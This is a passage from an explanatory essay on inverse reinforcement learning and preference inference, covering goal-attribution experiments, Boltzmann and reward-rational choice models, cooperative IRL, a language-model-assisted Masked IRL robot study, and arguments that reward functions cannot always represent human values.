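The last-move rule does almost as well as planning in the first task, because something heading for a square has usually just moved towards it. A few mazes were designed so that the two would make different predictions. When the last move fitted squares A and B equally well, viewers who had seen the alien avoid the gap still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. In the third task, only the model that allowed for stops on the way did well. So people seem to reason from plans, but the kind of goal they consider changes with the task.

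None of this shows that people reason correctly about goals. The dots had no goals, so no goal that people attributed to them could be correct, and the correlations measure only how closely the model's inferences match people's. Baker and colleagues also cite evidence that adults see mental states in moving shapes even when told not to. An observer's strong impression that something has a goal is therefore rather weak evidence that it has one.

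Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum state explicitly in *Learning Structured Preferences* that models of this kind describe people as assuming each other to be rational, whether or not they are. They studied single choices instead of movements. In one story, John books a holiday with three days on the beach and four on a cruise instead of one with four days on the beach and two on a cruise. The next year he can have five days of each, or eight on the beach and two on the cruise, and participants had to say which he should take.

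In other stories, the two goods were useful only together, like bicycle wheels and frames, or could replace each other, like two brands of cherry soda. The 480 participants reasoned differently about goods that were useful only together, as a model with the right utility function predicts, but simple rules fitted their answers about as well. For goods that could replace each other, the rule "take the option with the most of whatever he seems to like better" correlated with people's answers at 0.76 to 0.96, compared with 0.83 to 0.95 for the utility model. So people notice how goods work together, but the experiment doesn't show that they calculate utilities. Participants were also asked what John *should* do, although they had little to go on except what he had done before.

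The slot-machine study mentioned at the start, *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, did have right answers, because each of the three machines dispensed foods in fixed proportions. Before watching anyone play, the 43 participants learned what two men liked to eat, one with tastes like their own and one with opposite tastes. On a third of the trials they chose a machine themselves, knowing they would get to eat the food from one of those choices.

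Participants picked the best machine for themselves about equally often after watching either man, but they picked the worst one more often after watching the man with opposite tastes. To make the comparison fair, the study let the imitation model reverse a man's choices when his tastes differed from the participant's. Inverse RL still explained almost every participant's choices better, mainly because it better predicted how often they chose the middling machine. Activity in one area near the front of the brain was the evidence that participants tracked each machine's worth to the man choosing.

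But these participants already knew the men's tastes and were working out what the machines paid, whereas the observer in the hallway knows the building and is working out the tastes. The study is good evidence that people can combine someone's preferences with his actions to learn about the world, but it doesn't measure how well they discover preferences they don't know.

### Other evidence of what someone wants

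Strict revealed preference theory admits only choices as evidence. Beck objects that what people say, and what psychologists and neuroscientists learn about them, can also help determine their preferences. People can state preferences that their choices can't reveal. For example, someone may prefer spring to autumn, but she will never have to choose between them.

Different kinds of evidence also suit different purposes. If a dieter eats a doughnut and says he wishes he hadn't, the fact that he ate it better predicts what he will do tomorrow, but his stated regret is probably a better guide to how to help him.

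Jeon and colleagues, whose derivation of Boltzmann choice came up earlier, showed in 2020 how to put all such evidence on one scale. They treat everything a person does to convey what she wants as a choice from a set of options $C$, some of which may be only implicit. Each option $c$ stands for some outcome $\psi(c)$, and Boltzmann choice gives the probability of each option:

$$P(c\mid R)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R(\psi(c))]}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R(\psi(c'))]}}$$

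When someone pushes a robot's arm away from a vase, she is choosing the new path over the arm's original one. When she switches the robot off, she is choosing for it to stop rather than carry on. When she gives it an instruction, she is choosing that instruction over everything else she could have said.

In the hallway example, with $\beta=2$, we can compare how well three kinds of evidence separate a visitor who wants only the book from one who wants the book and the snack equally:

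| Evidence | Probability if she wants only the book | Probability if she wants both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| She walks to the book | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| Asked "book or snack?", she says "book" | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Free to ask for either, both or neither, she asks for the book | 0.44 | 0.10 | 4.2 |

The request is the most informative evidence, because a visitor who wanted both could have said so. If she thought she was allowed only one thing, the ratio would drop to 1.7. The observer therefore has to know which options she had in mind, and people rarely mention the requests they considered but didn't make. People also choose their words for reasons other than the outcome. For example, a polite guest may ask for the snack because it is less trouble.

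People can easily compare two pieces of behaviour, but Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) note in *Masked IRL* that each comparison carries at most one bit of information about the reward, so researchers often need thousands of them to learn a single reward function.

A person may also act differently because somebody is learning from her. In *cooperative IRL*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a machine act in the same environment to earn the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so she has a reason to teach the machine. Suppose she values the book at 1 and the snack at 0.8. If she ignores the machine, she will always go to the book, which is worth 0.9 from the entrance, and the machine will learn very little about the snack. If she fetches the snack once, she gives up 0.1 on that visit, but the machine can then infer what to bring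 her when the book is out on loan.

The two kinds of behaviour call for different interpretations. An observer who mistakes a lesson for an ordinary visit will think she likes the snack more than she does. One who mistakes ordinary visits for lessons will take her never pointing out the snack as a sign that she doesn't want it. Cooperative IRL also assumes that she knows her own reward function and is good at teaching it.

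### Settling an ambiguous demonstration with words

Shipps (2026), in *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, describes a robot that has to put coffee on a woman's desk while she is on a video call. She can show it what to do by guiding its arm along a curved path, but the curve could mean she wants it to avoid the laptop, stay close to her, or move in curves. She can also say "stay away", but that doesn't tell the robot what to stay away from.

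Hwang and colleagues combine the two. They give a large language model the vague instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration departs from the shortest path near the laptop, the model can expand the instruction to "stay away from the laptop". In a second step, a language model marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene matter for this instruction. The researchers then fit a reward function by maximum entropy IRL with an added penalty:

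$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$ measures how much the reward changes when random noise is added to each number that the language model marked as irrelevant. It therefore penalises a reward function that depends on the height of the table when the instruction was about the laptop. This is another prior over goals, and it comes from what the person said.

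In simulation, the researchers gave an artificial user one of 242 preferences, built from five features such as the distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug. They tested the learned rewards by how often the better of two paths received the higher reward. A method that received the same instructions but used no penalty needed 4.7 times as much data to do equally well. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked when the researchers marked them perfectly, but worked badly when the language model marked them, because a number deleted by mistake cannot be recovered.

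In a test with only six simple preferences, the language model found the intended meaning of vague instructions 76 per cent of the time. Two experts also gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm. With the penalty, the path that scored best under the learned reward fell short of the true best path by 45 per cent less than without it.

The experts demonstrated preferences that somebody had given them, so the researchers knew what each demonstration was meant to show. The instructions also named every feature that mattered, except where the researchers had deliberately made them vague. Real instructions leave out whatever seems too obvious to say. For "stay away from the laptop", Hwang and colleagues count only the positions of the arm and the laptop as relevant, so the penalty pushes the reward function to ignore whether the mug is upright. Enough demonstrations with an upright mug can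 outweigh the penalty, but after only one or two, the robot may still tilt the mug and spill coffee on the desk.

### Whether a reward function is the right form

Contrary to what we have assumed so far, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a reward function, which assigns a number to everything that might happen, often can't represent what people want.

A reward function can compare any two outcomes, but people can't always do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can't say whether she would rather see the pyramids destroyed or the giant panda die out. Such cases are easy to mistake for indifference. Suppose a woman can't decide between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician, and an observer gives the two careers equal rewards. A £500 bonus for medicine should then settle the matter, but it doesn't. The observer could conclude that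 £500 means almost nothing to her, but that would wrongly predict that she ignores a £500 difference in price when she buys a phone.

More observation helps only if the person being observed has a preference to find. She may have an answer that she would reach by thinking the question over. She may also be able to settle it in several ways, in which case she has no preference until she makes up her mind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people generally construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that an observer should try to learn those reasons and values. It adds that preferences change over time and between contexts.

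Ordinary rewards also depend only on the current state and action, so they can't express a wish such as "if I borrow something, I want to return it". The observer can add the history to the state, but if rewards can depend on the whole history, every behaviour will fit some goal. The paper suggests richer forms that still rule out some behaviours, including logical formulas about the order of events and utilities with several components.

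One defence of reward functions is that people whose preferences don't fit one are making a mistake. The standard argument concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. After three swaps she has her original stamp back and has lost 30 cents. This is a good argument against circular preferences, if she really would keep paying. But the woman who can't choose between two careers doesn't have circular preferences, and she can refuse to swap. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that agents don't need a utility function to avoid this kind of exploitation.

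Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes a different proposal in *On Goal-Models* (2026). A *goal-model* represents how someone wants the world to be, just as a world-model represents how they think it is. An architect with a cathedral in mind knows how the parts should fit together and keeps moving the work in that direction. She may not know how to score cathedrals that fall short, or whether she would accept a gamble between two of them. Ngo compares this to a rocket locked on to a target, which keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss on one side or the other.

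If people are like this, an observer should try to infer both their target and how they steer towards it. Many of the numbers in a fitted reward function would then represent comparisons that people have never made. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and it does not yet include a method for fitting a goal-model to behaviour.

A commenter on Ngo's post suggests that the two views might fit together, because one can sometimes derive a utility function from a goal-model, at least approximately and for a limited range of situations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* comes close to agreeing. It calls the assumption that people maximise utility wildly successful as a basis for economics, and its objection to learning rewards applies mainly outside narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one thing against another. Choosing a route is such a task, since a driver who can't decide between two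 roads will take the one with fewer traffic lights. But £500 doesn't bring the woman any closer to choosing between medicine and music.
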